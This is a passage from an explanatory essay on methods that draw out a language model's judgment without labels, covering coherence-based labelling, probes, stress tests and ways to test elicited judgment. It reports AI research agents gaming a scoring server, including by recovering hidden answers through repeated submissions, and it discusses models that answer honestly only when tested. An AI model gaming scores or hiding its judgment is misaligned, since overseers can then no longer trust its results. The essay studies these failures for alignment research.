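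To test a task beyond human ability, the team used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five people labelled 100 pairs and were right 60% of the time. Llama reached about 80% with its own labels, the same as with the correct ones. The clues to a writer's gender are probably small differences in style across a huge number of texts, which a model can pick up in pretraining but no reader has counted.

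This is a case of drawing out an ability that the human supervisors lacked. But the model was "beyond human" only in that it beat five annotators at a task whose answers the bloggers had supplied. A blogger's gender is also a familiar idea, so the model only had to apply it better than people could. This argument uses "beyond human" in a stricter sense, in which nobody could recognise the better answer when the model gave it.

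The team also checked whether the method only looks good because models tolerate bad labels. They made another set of labels that was equally accurate but had random errors, and prompting the model with these gave worse results than prompting it with its own labels. They suspect the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task more closely. That helps when its understanding is sound, but if the model consistently misunderstands something, its own labels will contain that misunderstanding.

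In the most ambitious experiment, the team trained a reward model on labels from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet for 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a chatbot against it. On average, this chatbot scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's own high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so the comparison doesn't show whether either chatbot's judgment went beyond what raters would approve.

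The method fails when the relevant idea isn't already salient to the model. In one test, the team made pairs of poems and defined the better one as the one that mentioned the sun. The model was asked only to pick the better poem, so its labels were no better than guesses. This test was designed to be impossible, but the method could fail in a similar way on real tasks. If a model mainly associates good company strategy with what business writers admire, the method would find a coherent set of labels for that idea, and the score would not show the mistake.

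### When something stands out more than the truth

An older method without labels is contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced in 2022. It trains a probe to give a statement a probability *p* of being true and its opposite a probability *q*, by making this quantity small:

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident. A probe that detects truth can make both terms small, but so can one that detects any other property that a statement has and its opposite lacks. If the prompt mentions that a character called Alice agrees with the statement, the probe can learn to detect what Alice thinks and make both terms zero. On the three standard tasks, this method was only 67%, 63% and 53% accurate, well below the accuracy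 of internal coherence maximization.

Canavan and colleagues, whose stress tests included the comparison of numbers and computer commands described earlier, also tested whether newer methods share the weakness. They used a stand-in for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute. In it, the model labels examples, then labels them again with its first labels included in the prompt. An earlier comparison had found the stand-in about as accurate as the full method. They also tested several kinds of probe.

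They first added a distraction to the school mathematics problems. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less noticeable to the models.

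Real statements contain distractions without anyone adding them. For example, one dataset contains political claims that fact-checkers have rated, and each claim also leans towards one party. Canavan and colleagues found that every method could identify the political leaning, but nearly every method still sorted the claims by politics when the target was truth. The only exceptions were a group of methods that combined many probes.

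Another test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Some methods separated right solutions from wrong ones well, but all of them were almost as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. This is a serious problem for ethics, because a confident verdict on a disputed moral question might reflect something the model has worked out or only its habit of taking sides.

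Most methods also became poor at spotting malicious computer commands when 99% of the training examples were safe ones. Without labels, a developer doesn't know how many examples of each kind there are, so can't easily correct for the imbalance. Combining methods helped with some of the problems but didn't reliably solve any of them.

In these tests, Canavan and colleagues didn't try any method that trains the whole model on its labels, which is how internal coherence maximization got its best results, and they describe some of their datasets as unrealistic. Still, when the methods failed, they tended to draw out whatever property stood out most to the model, and on disputed questions that may well be popularity or political leaning.

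### AI researchers that improve the score

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to learn from a weak supervisor. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were given computers, a shared forum and a server that reported the performance gap recovered for any set of predictions. The supervisor had about 0.5 billion weights and the student 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer.

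Two researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, vague starting idea helped a lot, because otherwise they soon converged on similar methods.

One of their methods, which recovered 0.93, relies mainly on consistency. It trains a probe by contrast-consistent search and gives more weight to examples where the probe and the weak supervisor agree. After training the student on the weighted examples, it tries small random changes to the student's parameters, favouring those that make the student confident and its verdict the same whichever reply comes first.

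The methods carried over only partly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They think the cause may be the simple way they asked the model for its preferences.

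The agents also found ways to raise the score without drawing anything out of the student. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others recovered hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, submitting again and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries it found.

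Some of the tricks also worked on harder test questions from the same field, because those questions had the same patterns. So a method can pass a test on new questions without drawing out what the model knows. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, as they did.

Anthropic chose this research problem because a program can score it. The agents' success is therefore outcome-based improvement in a checkable domain, as expected from step 1. Anthropic hopes that a method good enough on many checkable tasks could then be used to train AI systems to evaluate tasks that people can't check. This would require the method to transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, which step 5 gives reason to doubt. A method that scores 0.97 on chatbot preferences might recover most, some or none of a model's moral judgment.

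### Testing elicited judgment without an answer key

Researchers have proposed several ways to test a method before relying on it where no answers exist. One, called sandwiching, is to train a model on non-experts' labels and have experts grade it. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. This test would also suit step 4. For example, if people without medical training get 55% of a set of diagnoses right, a model trained on their labels gets about 75% right, and training on doctors' labels would bring it to 85%, the method has recovered two-thirds of the gap between 55% and 85%. This is a better test than using a small model as the supervisor, because the supervisor's mistakes are ones that people make.

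But the doctors' opinions serve as the answer key. If doctors and laypeople share a mistake, a model loses marks for avoiding it. Sandwiching can therefore show that a method matches experts but not that it surpasses them. Leike notes that, in practice, developers will also eventually run out of better experts to hire.

Training models on easy questions has given encouraging results on hard ones, within the range people can check. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), models trained only on easy questions recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. The benefit of easy training may begin to shrink when the gap in difficulty becomes large enough. The gap would be wider still for questions beyond all human experts, and no experiment with a human answer key can measure how well models trained on easier questions would answer them.

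Another option, as with training proxies, is to use questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. In many of the results above, the model may have seen the test answers in pretraining, and these questions avoid that problem. The internal coherence maximization experiments couldn't rule it out for Llama, because Meta hasn't released the text it trained on.

The most informative questions would be those on which experts turned out to be wrong, but they would be rare. Suppose a method is tested on 500 new yes/no questions, and the experts unanimously give the wrong answer to ten of them. Only those ten show whether the model can be right when all the experts are wrong. If it gets six of them right, its true success rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so it might be no better than a coin toss. More questions would narrow the range, but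 they would all be questions that events can settle, so a method that passed might still fail on questions that events can't settle, such as ethical ones.

A developer can test a model's consistency without knowing the correct answers, by rewording a question, swapping the order of two options, or checking whether its verdicts on related cases fit together. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists consistency among the properties that researchers may be able to measure without correct labels, along with how natural an idea is to the model and whether the model can disagree with its supervisor.

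As with forecasts, consistent answers can still be wrong. A slave owner in 1750 could have held consistent views, and so could a model that simulates him. An adviser who judges acts only by their results and one who forbids lying whatever the results could both pass every consistency test and still disagree. These tests also lose much of their value once developers train on them. If developers train a student to give the same verdict whatever the order of the options, it will pass a test of whether order affects its verdicts, even if those verdicts are no better.

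Leike suggests taking an answer and deliberately adding a flaw. A developer can be fairly sure the altered version is worse without knowing how good the original was, so a good judge should usually prefer the original. For example, the developer could add a false cost estimate to a plan for entering the Indian market and see whether the model notices. The flaws are hard to make natural, though, and a model may learn to spot the kind people insert but still miss the kind that occurs by itself.

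OpenAI had some experience of this when Leike worked there. It trained a model to find bugs that people had inserted into code, and the model became much better at finding them. People who used its criticisms to decide whether a program worked did slightly better on average, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. People can also only insert flaws that they can think of. Nobody in 1870 could have tested a model by inserting the aether into a good theory of light, because physicists believed in the aether and would have thought the theory without it was the flawed one.

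All these tests could also miss a model that hides its judgment on purpose, for example by answering honestly only when it detects a test. Canavan and colleagues leave this case out of their experiments. Leike argues that better elicitation would help with this too. If detecting bad behaviour is easier than carrying it out, a fully elicited model could monitor another of the same size and catch it misbehaving. But the developer would first have to know that the monitor reports everything it notices.
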